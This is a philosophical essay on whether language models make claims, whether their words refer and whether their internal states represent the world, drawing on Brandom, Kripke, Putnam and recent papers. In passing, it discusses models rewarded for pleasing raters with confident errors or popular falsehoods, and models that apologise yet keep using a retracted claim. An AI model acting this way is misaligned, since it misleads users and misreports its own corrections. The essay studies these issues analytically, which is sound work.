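Brandom requires more than inferential roles inside one thinker, but Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that language models suit his theory too. They point out that a model learns to go from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit" because its training text is full of such steps, not because anyone programmed it with rules of logic. Arai and Tsugawa count this as material inference, since the model doesn't need the extra premise that all apples are fruit. Whatever formal logic the model can do grows out of material inference, and Brandom likewise explains formal logic in terms of material inference.

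They also find something like anaphora. When BERT, an early language model, processes "That pig is grunting, so it must be happy", one part of its attention mechanism links "it" strongly with "that" and "pig". This link connects words only to other words, not to an actual pig. They admit that the comparison with inferentialism is weaker for substitution, because a model doesn't identify singular terms by testing which replacements work in both directions.

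These parallels concern the inferential half of Brandom's theory, and a network could have all of them without anyone holding it to anything. For the social half, Arai and Tsugawa turn to truth. They propose a *consensus theory*, on which a community of language users determines what is true. In the case of a chatbot, people contribute to this through the feedback they give during training. Raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the one they preferred a higher score. The penalty for each comparison is

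−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the score of the preferred answer, *r*₂ is the score of the other one, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 0, the penalty is about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 2.13. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Arai and Tsugawa liken negative feedback to the sanctions by which people, on Brandom's account, treat a performance as incorrect. They add that models can rate one another's answers, with no person involved.

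The comparison with sanctions is apt. Brandom's early hominids used sticks to enforce norms before they could talk, and low scores serve a similar purpose. But Hattiangadi's objection to the hominid example also applies here, since any finite set of ratings fits more than one norm. The formula also contains nothing about truth. If raters prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know", the mistake gets the higher score. On a consensus theory that takes these ratings as its standard, the mistake would be true, whereas Brandom insists that a whole community can be wrong about what its words apply to. Arai and Tsugawa have kept his account of assessment without his distinction between truth and agreement.

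They also conclude that language models don't represent the world, because nothing guarantees that a model's states match the facts. If somebody replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would come to believe the falsehood. But the same is true of people who read only false reports about a distant country, and we don't conclude that their beliefs are about nothing. A model with a false belief about apples would be misrepresenting apples, which is a way of representing them.

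Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that a model trained only on text fits hyperinferentialism, which counts only inferences between sentences, better than it fits Brandom's strong inferentialism, which includes perception. They say this is not a problem for their analysis because models that also process images could fit strong inferentialism. It is a considerable problem for text-only models, though, because Brandom rejects hyperinferentialism for words like "red". Such a model is almost the reverse of his parrot, since it can infer a great deal from "That's red" but has never responded to anything red.

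Arai and Tsugawa also discuss other tensions between Brandom's inferentialism and language models. Brandom reserves concepts for rational creatures, and they leave open whether models are rational in his sense. He also starts from whole propositions, whereas a network computes with continuous vectors. This mismatch may be less serious than they suppose, because brains don't obviously contain discrete propositions either, and Brandom assigns propositions to speakers based on their commitments, not on what is in their heads. Some critics think he overemphasizes assertion among the uses of language, and it isn't clear that a network processes assertions differently from greetings. Brandom also believes that the world itself has a conceptual structure, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models' output is not about the world.

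### Whether a chatbot makes claims

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton uses the example of a chatbot answering "The capital of France is Paris" to ask whether a system without a mind could take part in linguistic practice. Brandom's followers hold that the chatbot has said something only if it has undertaken a commitment.

According to Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026), the original article argues that language models do not reason in the way inferentialists require. The argument relies on Brandom's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in a way that fits it. A child learns to speak among people who treat her remarks as commitments, challenge them and expect her to correct them, whereas a language model learns which words tend to follow which others. Human feedback adjusts these tendencies but, according to the article, doesn't make the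 model answerable for anything. Kublikowski (2025) likewise appeals to commitment and entitlement to explain what is distinctive about human intelligence.

Sambrotta goes through several ways of classifying what chatbots produce.

- A chatbot might assert things *by proxy*, as a spokesperson does for a firm. Sambrotta objects that there is usually no identifiable person or body on whose behalf it speaks.
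- Its outputs might be *proto-assertions*, like those of a child who is still learning. Sambrotta replies that the child has a partial grasp of the norms of inference, while the model responds only to statistical norms about words.
- Users might be engaged in *make-believe*, treating the outputs as if a responsible agent had made them. Sambrotta accepts much of this and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without the commitments.

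The objection to treating chatbots as proxies is weaker for some than for others. When a shop's chatbot quotes a price, the shop seems to be quoting it. A general-purpose chatbot that answers a question about Roman history does not so obviously speak for anyone.

The objection to proto-assertion depends on the claim that statistical norms and norms of inference are of different kinds. The training objective is defined only over tokens, but a network may have to track what follows from what in order to predict the end of a proof or a cross-examination. Inferring "responds only to patterns of words" from "trained to predict words" looks like the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. Sambrotta's point about answerability is better, because tracking what follows from a claim isn't the same as being bound by it.

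On Boghossian's account, a person who infers one thing from another must *take* the premises to support the conclusion. Taking is something she does, and she can do it badly. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) points out that someone who takes a bad reason to be a good one has still made an inference, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent has still seen it. A model could therefore produce bad arguments and still be making inferences. Good arguments don't show that it is making them, however, if a system could produce such arguments without taking any premises to support a conclusion.

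Some inferentialists are more open to the idea that machines have concepts. Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the awareness that animals have, from *sapience*, the ability to use concepts. Many philosophers think that sapience requires sentience, but Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) among proposals that sapience might be possible without it. If it is, a chatbot's lack of feeling would not show that it has no concepts.

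### What Brandom asked of a machine

In the lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*, Brandom (2007) considered what it would take for a computer to say something. He accepted the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who talk to it can't tell it from a human speaker. If the machine remained indistinguishable however long the conversation and whatever the topic, he saw "just no point" in denying that it was really talking.

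This is in tension with how critics of language models use Brandom. Sambrotta holds that indistinguishable behaviour is not enough for understanding, and takes Brandom's rejection of regularities to show why. The two positions are compatible if the test is only a way of finding out who can talk, and the norms are what constitute talking. But then a machine that passed Brandom's version of the test would count as a speaker, and the critics would need to identify how present models fall short of it.

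Brandom doubted that programming could produce such a machine, though his reasons didn't depend on minds being biological. As he defined it, the claim behind artificial intelligence is that an algorithm could combine simpler abilities into the ability to talk, and that something that can't talk could have each of those simpler abilities. Similarly, long division consists of multiplication and subtraction in a certain order, and a pupil can learn both before learning to divide.

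Brandom thought the most likely obstacle was the updating of beliefs. A speaker who accepts a new claim has to adjust her other commitments, and which ones depends on everything else she accepts. She also has to ignore a great deal. Brandom borrows an example from Fodor, who called every particle in the universe a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge was on. Turning on the fridge makes the particles in the floor fridgeons, but a sensible person does not wonder whether the floor will still bear her weight. Yet every property is relevant to some inference, since someone could always describe circumstances in which it mattered.

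Only creatures with language can consider properties as odd as this one, so only they have to learn to ignore them. Brandom therefore found it implausible that an algorithm could build that skill from the abilities of creatures without language, though he said he had no conclusive argument.

Infants do learn to talk, and he explained this by training, which he contrasted with algorithms. In each round, the pupil responds to something, the trainer responds to the pupil, and the pupil's dispositions change. Nobody can say in advance which lessons will work, and the same lessons may succeed with one kind of creature and fail with another.

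A language model combines the two routes that Brandom kept apart, training and algorithms. Its training follows much the same pattern, from a request to an answer to a score to a change in the weights. Once trained, the network runs an algorithm made up mostly of multiplications and additions, which a pocket calculator can do. If a model can update its commitments as well as a competent speaker does, then simple abilities are enough, though it took training to find the right arrangement of them. Brandom's doubt about algorithms would then be mistaken, but his standard for what counts as talking would be unaffected. Researchers can investigate how well models update their commitments.

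### Testing whether a model keeps its commitments

Scorekeeping requires several abilities, and a test of one may provide little evidence about the others. Suppose a model has generated the claims that every yacht in a certain harbour is a sloop, a type of boat with one mast, and that the *Heron* is there.

| What a scorekeeper must do | A test | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the consequences of a claim | Ask, some messages later, how many masts the *Heron* has | The model gives some other number |
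| Notice incompatible claims | Report that the *Heron* has two masts | The model accepts the report and keeps both earlier claims |
| Retract | Show that the harbour list was out of date, then ask a question that depended on it | The model apologises and goes on using the list |
| Answer challenges | Challenge a correct claim, once with a good reason and once with none | The model gives way equally often in both cases |
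| Keep score on others | Have the user contradict something the user said earlier | The model adopts the new claim without comment |

A model picks its words partly at random, so one exchange is weak evidence. A researcher would have to repeat each test with different wording and unfamiliar topics, and compare the results with people's. The test of retraction is probably the most revealing. A model can learn to write "You're right, I was mistaken" as a polite reply, and only its later answers show whether it has stopped relying on the claim it retracted.

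Two proposals from 2026 try to measure parts of this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* defines "epistemic obligations". For example, a speaker who asserts that Paris is the capital of France may not go on to deny that Paris is a city in France, or that France is a sovereign country. The proposed measure of "epistemic stability" builds on such cases, so it checks for more than outright self-contradiction. A researcher still has to decide which further claims an assertion commits a speaker to. This is easy in the Paris example but harder for a disputed theory in economics, where her decisions would reflect her own view of what the theory implies.

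*Saying More Than They Know* (2026) deals with entitlement and aims to measure how far a text's confidence exceeds its support, by scoring the strength of its wording separately from its evidence. If a text calls an effect large and the evidence settled, readers may use these claims as premises, and the system that produced them will never have to answer for the result. The measure would be useful for finding overconfident writing. It couldn't distinguish a model that makes irresponsible assertions from one that makes no assertions, since people who exaggerate are still asserting something.

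A model could be consistent, keeping every commitment it made, and still be wrong about all of them. Poibeau similarly observes in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer successfully and still produce false or unstable claims. He therefore turns to assertion and accountability, which a theory of reference does not cover.

Suppose a model passed every test in the table. On Block's view, this would be good evidence that it has the relevant conceptual roles, because the tests reveal how its states affect one another. For Brandom, it would show that the model behaves as a committed speaker would, but whether the model *is* committed also depends on other people. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that scorekeeping requires each side to assess the other and be accountable to it. A reader who attributes a commitment to a chatbot and judges whether the chatbot is entitled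 to it provides assessment in only one direction.

This creates a difficulty for the critics too, because if others confer the status of being committed, a model's statistical training can't by itself rule that status out. People already ask chatbots for reasons, repeat their claims on their authority, and stop trusting them after enough mistakes, which is much of what scorekeepers do to one another. If a model must also be sensitive to norms itself, how it behaves when challenged becomes relevant again. The critics then have to say what this sensitivity involves beyond such behaviour. They can't require the model to have contentful thoughts about norms, because Brandom's account was supposed to explain where content comes from.

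It is also unclear who or what would hold the commitment. A person who withdraws a claim remains bound by the withdrawal, but a chatbot with no record of past conversations may make the same claim to the next user. One model can also hold thousands of conversations at once, asserting in some what it denies in others. Users could keep score on a single conversation, but a penalty means little to a speaker that no longer exists when the conversation ends. If they kept score on the model as a whole, it would nearly always have incompatible commitments. They could instead keep score on the company that runs the model, which can issue corrections and pay damages, but then the commitments would belong to the company.

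## Whether language models' words inherit reference from human use

The place names in a printed timetable refer to real towns, even though the printing press undertakes no commitments. The words a chatbot displays might likewise refer even if the chatbot never makes a claim. Unlike the timetable, though, the chatbot's sentences have no human author.

### The octopus on the cable

The octopus example that Piantadosi and Hill replied to comes from a 2020 paper by Bender and Koller, who argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as any observable expression of language, such as marks, pixels or movements of the mouth. Meaning, in their sense, is the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

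In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through a telegraph cable on the seabed. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good enough at finding patterns to learn to predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus could not give useful advice, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

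The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. The system's training data contains only forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from data that shows only one side of it.

Someone who had a list of telephone numbers without the names could find patterns in the numbers, but could not learn whose they were.

Current models give sensible advice about bears after processing a great deal of text about them, so a system can do more with form than the end of the story implies. This doesn't refute the argument, because a system might give good advice about bears without knowing what "bear" means.

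The second premise is false of many current models, which also receive captioned photographs and the results of running code. But there are no photographs of Aristotle, and a photograph doesn't show what the writer of its caption intended to communicate. If meaning is a relation to such intentions, pictures supply only part of what was missing. The other two premises don't concern what a particular model receives, so new kinds of input don't affect them.

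Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that this argument is mainly about what a system can learn, while their question is whether the words it produces refer. A person can use a word that refers while knowing hardly anything about its referent, and Mandelkern and Linzen think the same may be true of a model.

### Semantic externalism

According to a theory that Kripke attributed to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever fits the information that speakers associate with it. Mandelkern and Linzen use an example like Kripke's to show what is wrong with this theory. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about Peano, which says that he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved it. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fits his information,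 it would refer to Gödel, and the message would be true. But the message is false, because it is about Giuseppe Peano, even though Luke could not tell him apart from Gödel.

Kripke proposed that a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who talk about him to others. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to him even if she can't identify him or remember where she first heard the name.

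Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds. He took his case of H₂O and XYZ to show that people who know no chemistry refer to whichever liquid their community has been calling "water". He also observed that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. According to Putnam, it does so because she defers to people who can tell the trees apart.

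Tyler Burge extended the point to thoughts. In his example, a patient tells his doctor that the arthritis in his joints has spread to his thigh. The doctor says that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis. If the same man, with the same aches, had lived in a community that used "arthritis" for pains in the thigh as well, he would have had a true belief about a different ailment.

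These cases support *semantic externalism*, the view that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on the speaker's community, history and surroundings. If it is correct, a speaker can refer with much less knowledge than the older theory required.

### Reference through a word's history

Suppose Luke reads an article and then writes a message that falsely credits Peano with proving a theorem. If ants crossing a patch of sand happened to leave a trail shaped like that message, the trail would not refer to Peano, because he had no part in producing it. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or the message. If a model learns from the same article and produces the same false sentence, its word "Peano" also has a history that leads back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's inputs are "not just forms, but forms with particular histories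 of referential use". The model has no access to this history, but Luke doesn't know it either, since he thinks the name leads back to the man who proved the theorem.

They add the case of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber whose only link to the outside is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. He learns to use it well, and one day he writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Most of us would say that he had referred to Peano. The example shows that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has a human mind and can presumably intend to use words as others do, so it doesn't show that a system without intentions could refer.

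Mandelkern and Linzen accept that their argument is not decisive. It concerns whether a model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself does. It also requires that the model belong to a speech community in the relevant sense. Chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, which is some evidence that they belong to one. But membership may require an implicit intention to use words as the community uses them, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have such an intention. They warn against asking more of models than of children, who refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is.

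### Training in place of intention

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to show that a language model's words can inherit reference from human use without the model intending to preserve that reference. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states at all. This seems to conflict with Kripke, who said that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain of uses that links the name to the emperor.

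Koch separates learning a name from using it later. People use familiar names automatically, without intending each time to follow earlier speakers. Later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from the established use, which is trivially true of a system with no intentions. When a speaker first learns a name, however, something has to connect her future use with other people's past use. In people this is an intention, but Koch argues that a language model's design makes the connection instead, because developers build models to use words as the training text uses them. He thinks the same holds for words such as "water" and "gold", since Kripke held that they spread through a community in much the same way as names.

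Gareth Evans, another externalist, objected to Kripke's theory because a name can change its reference without anyone intending it to. "Madagascar", for example, once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information speakers associate with it. Koch adapts this to language models by counting a model's data about the words surrounding a name as the relevant information. People wrote those words, so the source of the information is whatever they were writing about.

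*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* objects that training does not continue a chain of communication, because training uses sentences only as data about which words follow which. A researcher who counts how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy does not thereby join the philosophers' conversation. But a model produces further uses of the words, while the researcher produces only a number. Treating words only as data also need not stop them from referring, since the names on a photocopy still refer even though the photocopier responds only to light and dark.

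A more serious worry about Koch's account is that training might preserve patterns of words without keeping their sources apart. If a model merges the lives of two chemists called John Smith into one biography, the name in that biography has two sources, and perhaps neither is the main one. Koch's argument is strongest for names and kinds that come up often in the training text and are clearly distinguished there.

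### Water and oxygen

Ostertag argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not generally explain why it refers to one thing rather than another. A good explanation cites a difference between what happened and what might have happened instead. Untreated syphilis explains why John developed paresis and his friends, who didn't have syphilis, did not. But only about one in ten untreated patients develops paresis, so John's syphilis doesn't explain why he developed paresis when another untreated patient didn't.

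By this standard, history explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since XYZ played no part in how people here came to use the word, but not why it refers to H₂O rather than *oxygen*. Whenever people used the word in the presence of H₂O, oxygen was there too. This is also true of any original naming ceremony, so tracing the word back to one doesn't help.

An externalist might say that we defer to chemists, who apply "water" to pure H₂O and not to pure oxygen. Ostertag replies that even chemists use the word in several ways. A chemist who wants a glass of water will accept an impure sample, and one who needs a warm bath for a reaction means something different by "water" from one studying the effects of isotopes. The externalist has to say which of these uses the rest of us defer to, and Ostertag doubts they can do so without bringing back the beliefs and abilities that history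 was supposed to make unnecessary.

The best reply distinguishes between giving a word its reference and passing that reference on. Mandelkern and Linzen's examples show that a person who borrows a word needs no special beliefs or abilities, though the people who established it may well have needed them. For example, their refusal to call air "water" counts against the word referring to oxygen, as in Dretske's test of what a child means by it. If something about human use makes "water" refer to water and not to oxygen, a model's word can inherit that reference even if the model lacks whatever fixed it.

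Ostertag's argument refutes naive externalism, his name for the view that a causal history alone is enough for words to refer. He acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this view. He also grants that a model's words could refer if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference to other speakers, but he doubts that either condition holds.

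### The qua problem

Suppose the first person to say "rabbit" was pointing to an animal in a field. The animal was a rabbit, but it was also a mammal and a pest. A causal chain leading back to it doesn't determine which of these kinds the word named. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as", because the question is whether the speaker named the animal *as* a rabbit or *as* a mammal.

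Further uses of a word rule out some of its possible meanings. If people refuse to apply "rabbit" to dogs, the word doesn't mean *mammal*. But no refusal rules out Quine's alternative meaning, *undetached rabbit part*, and a proper name such as "Flopsy" has the same problem.

The usual solution is that the person introducing the word has a general category in mind. Kripke's imagined definition of gold, which Koch quotes, begins "Gold is the substance instantiated by the items over there". Koch also uses Christian Nimtz's formula that something is water if it is the same liquid as that in a certain sample. The word "liquid" helps to exclude oxygen. But the formula works only if the speaker's thoughts about liquids and sameness already have determinate content, and Quine's linguist could translate an expression for sameness in more than one way. Externalism about words therefore relies on some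 other account of how thoughts get their content.

A model that repeats the word "rabbit" doesn't have to solve the qua problem again, because its word inherits whatever solution human speakers have. But if it introduces a new word for something in a photograph, it can't inherit a solution, because no earlier speaker has settled what kind of thing the word applies to.

### The internalist reply

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism for people as well as models. They hold that words are instructions to systems in the mind, and that people, not words, refer. On their view, the ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is that the reader assumes Luke meant something.

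Baggio and Murphy also argue that causal histories suit only a narrow class of words. It is hard to say what object or event the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. Words such as "here" and "us" depend on the speaker's situation, and a language model has no obvious location for "here" to pick out. Descriptions of ordinary events also pose a problem. If John and James are hunting each other, we might say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences describe one event, that event is both skilful and not skilful. Baggio and Murphy take this to show that the sentences reflect how people think about the event rather than the properties of something outside the mind.

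They are right that the argument is limited in scope. The case for inherited reference is good for "Peano" and "water", weaker for "democracy", and doesn't apply to "here" without a further account of where the speaker is. But these limits don't weaken the case for names and natural-kind terms, the words for which externalists made it.

Their claim that only people refer is harder to reconcile with their wish to judge a chatbot's statements true or false. They suggest that an AI system's summary of research on electrons can be *about* electrons because the human word "electron" stands for them, although neither the system nor its words refer to anything. But if the summary is false because of what electrons are like, and human use of "electron" explains why the summary's truth depends on electrons, this is close to what Mandelkern and Linzen mean when they say the word refers. The remaining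 disagreement is largely about whether to call this relation reference.

Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think it obvious that its output would have no philosophical significance, even if the model were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can agree, on the grounds that only the Wikipedia model learned from words that people had used to refer, even if the two networks were identical.

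### Whether reference requires intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but argue that a speaker's intentions are still necessary. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said seems false, even though her listeners would naturally take "bat" to mean a cricket bat, which would make it true. Her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about.

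They then generalise from ambiguous words to all words. Any set of marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. The speaker's intention helps determine which of the two she is speaking. This intention needn't be a conscious thought. It can be the fact that a particular concept led her to use a word, as when her concept of the mammal leads her to say "bat".

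They argue that a language model has nothing that plays this role. Its tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units, it is trained only to predict tokens, and it represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word stands for the animal or the sports equipment.

The last claim is true only of the vector a token has when it enters the network, before attention changes it. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on the early model BERT in which the vectors for different senses of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters. If an implicit intention is just a state that distinguishes the two meanings and causes the word, a model might have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a cluster is not a concept until something makes it *about* bats, but that would add a requirement.

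Intentions also needn't be present when a system produces its words. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account and receive automatic messages from a bank. "Samuel" refers to the father in some messages and to the son in others, depending on which customer record produced the message. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, and the article explains the reference by general intentions that the bank and its customers share. Something similar could be true of a chatbot that answers a question about a particular Samuel.

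Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that a photocopy of a book has meaning, because it preserves the meaning the author gave the text. This leaves room for derived meaning in a system that has no intentions of its own. Sita's case shows that an intention can override context, but context and history may still settle meaning when there is no intention. Where they don't decide between two readings, a model's sentence may have no determinate meaning, though it doesn't follow that all its sentences are meaningless.

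### Libraries and new names

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald use the term *bibliotechnism* for the view that language models are like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, a model's words can refer only *derivatively*, through words that people used. For example, if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet.

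Language models, unlike photocopiers, also produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald consider a program that copies single words at random from its training text. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet. But if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because the words came together by accident. A second program replaces the name in that sentence with another. Its output, "Plato was born in 1564", is false and therefore meaningful, even if nobody has ever written it. This program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. A language model, they argue, preserves *intelligibility*. If people can understand its training text, they can generally understand its output, while a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. This adds to Koch's account, which explains how single words keep their reference but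 not how new combinations get a meaning.

New *names* are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. The model wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that ended the Terror. Lederman and Mahowald think the name refers to Robespierre, though nobody had used it for him before. In another example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts. The picture is new, so no name in the training text could have referred to those parts.

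They consider whether human intentions could give such names their reference and find a problem with each suggestion.

| Whose intentions | The problem |
|---|---|
| Raters who gave feedback during training | Models without such feedback could probably coin names too |
| Developers | One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another might build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred |
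| The user | A random process could have produced the prompt |
| Readers | If a frog's croak before wet nights sounded like "rain", people could learn from it, but the croak would not be a word |

A defender of the library comparison could also appeal to Koch's point that a model could in principle introduce a name through a description. "Marion Starlight" might then refer to whoever fits the surrounding text, and its reference would depend on inherited expressions such as "Committee of Public Safety". This works well if the description fits exactly one thing, such as the only triangle in a picture, but less well for Marion Starlight, because Robespierre's ally Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and died on the same day. If a person had written the text, we could ask whom she had in mind.

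Lederman and Mahowald think the problem would be easy to solve if models had intentions. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when attributing them explains its behaviour well. The explanation should yield accurate predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and the predictions should be easy to derive. A desire for coffee explains a friend's trip to a café well, but a desire to reach the ground does not explain an apple's fall well, since we have no other way to tell when the apple has that desire. It is often much easier to predict a model's answers by attributing beliefs and goals to it than by calculating its next token, so interpretationists can say that it has them. Those who think an intention requires consciousness or a certain kind of internal state will reject this solution.

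### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this debate treats reference too much like a direct link between a word and a thing. In practice, we judge that someone is referring to Paris by how she uses the word over a conversation. She can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, connect the city with the Louvre, accept correction if she calls it the capital of Germany, and recognise it under another description. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and connections a *referential profile*.

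People's profiles of Paris differ. One person thinks of a childhood trip and another of a map, but they can still talk about the same city if their profiles overlap enough for them to correct each other. Human profiles also draw on perception, memory and feeling, which Rhee thinks language models lack. But people's dealings with Paris affect how they write about it, and training turns the recurring patterns in that writing into numerical relations among words and contexts. A model then has to select the part of the profile that fits the context. It needs different relations to continue "Paris is the capital of" than to continue a sentence about Paris, Texas.

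The proposal explains how a speaker or a model keeps track of a subject through a conversation, which a causal chain does not. But the profile alone does not determine the referent. Luke has hardly any profile for Peano, and what he has fits Gödel better. If a profile referred to whatever it fitted best, the proposal would amount to the theory that Kripke rejected. Rhee avoids this by presenting profiles as an extension of externalism. The history of "Peano" can connect Luke's word with Peano, while a richer profile would help him say true things about Peano and notice when he had confused the two men.

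### How determinate inherited reference is

Inherited reference is no more determinate than the human reference it copies. If nothing in human use makes "rabbit" refer to rabbits rather than to undetached rabbit parts, a chain that leads back to human use can't do so for a model's word. If the causal history of "Flopsy" excludes the dog as the referent when humans use the name, it also excludes the dog for a model that inherits the name. A profile doesn't help exclude the dog insofar as it consists of relations among sentences, because a permutation preserves all those relations.

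A model's words can also be less determinate than the human words they copy. A person who says "boot" usually has either footwear or the trunk of a car in mind, and a biographer usually knows which John Smith she is writing about. If the context doesn't show which is meant, a model that learned from both British and Canadian text, or that has merged two John Smiths, may have nothing comparable to determine it.

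Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English\*, that has the same sentences as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had written the same training text, a model would have learned the same weights and produced the same output. They conclude that models are not sensitive to intelligibility, but this doesn't follow, since speakers of English\* would understand the output as well as English speakers do. The example does show that nothing in the weights distinguishes the two languages. If the two models' words refer to different things, the difference must come from the people who wrote the text and the world they wrote about.

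## Whether states inside language models represent the world

The word "rabbit" in a model's output may refer to rabbits because people use the word that way, even if nothing inside the model represents rabbits. To find out whether anything inside the model does represent them, researchers need experiments on its internal states and an account of what would make a pattern of numbers represent something.

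### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads to more unknown symbols. He called the difficulty of connecting symbols with what they stand for the *symbol grounding problem*. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière extend the problem to language models, which compute with vectors, and ask whether these vectors can be about things outside language without a person to interpret them. The journal version (2026) argues that they can, even in a model that has no body and receives only text.

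Researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects, in the case of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Referential | The word or internal state with dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The word with stored images or sounds of dogs |
| Relational | The word with other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | One speaker's use of the word with another's |
| Epistemic | The word with a store of information about dogs |

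Coelho Mollo and Millière think referential grounding is the kind that matters because only it connects a representation with something that isn't itself a representation. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, though he thinks the problem remains unsolved. Coelho Mollo and Millière class inferential role as relational grounding and say that it can account for words like "and" but for little else. This is fair if inferential role covers only inferences between sentences, but it doesn't apply to Brandom's strong inferentialism, which also includes perception and action.

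They then draw two conditions from teleosemantics, the view that content depends on function. A state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

A model trained on text can meet the causal condition only indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. They dealt with the world, and the patterns in their writing reflect what they dealt with. Even word order can reflect events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", where the verbs follow the order of Caesar's actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people, like the model, have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because of what others have said.

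Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a problem for a theory that relies on single occurrences of a word. It is less of a problem for stable facts, such as where Paris is, because they affect many sentences in similar ways.

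### What feedback training selects for

The history condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting words, not for being right about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the later training. If the judges who compare a model's answers prefer the more accurate ones, internal states survive this training partly because they carry information about the world, and on this argument they thereby acquire the function of carrying it. The model may still give false answers, since a state can fail to perform its function.

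*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes the strong objection that this training directs a model's states towards human beliefs instead of the world. The model is rewarded when the judges approve, whether or not they are right. If most of them believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model that agrees with them earns the reward and one that corrects them doesn't. The frog's case is different because its ancestors benefited from food, and a pellet doesn't feed a frog, however much it looks like a fly.

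How strong this objection is depends on how the judges work. If they look up the answers, the facts have more influence on which states survive. Developers also train models on programming problems, where a computer runs the model's code and checks the output, so the reward depends on what the code does rather than on what anyone believes about it. This is a clearer case of a function that involves something outside the text, though it covers only a small part of the world.

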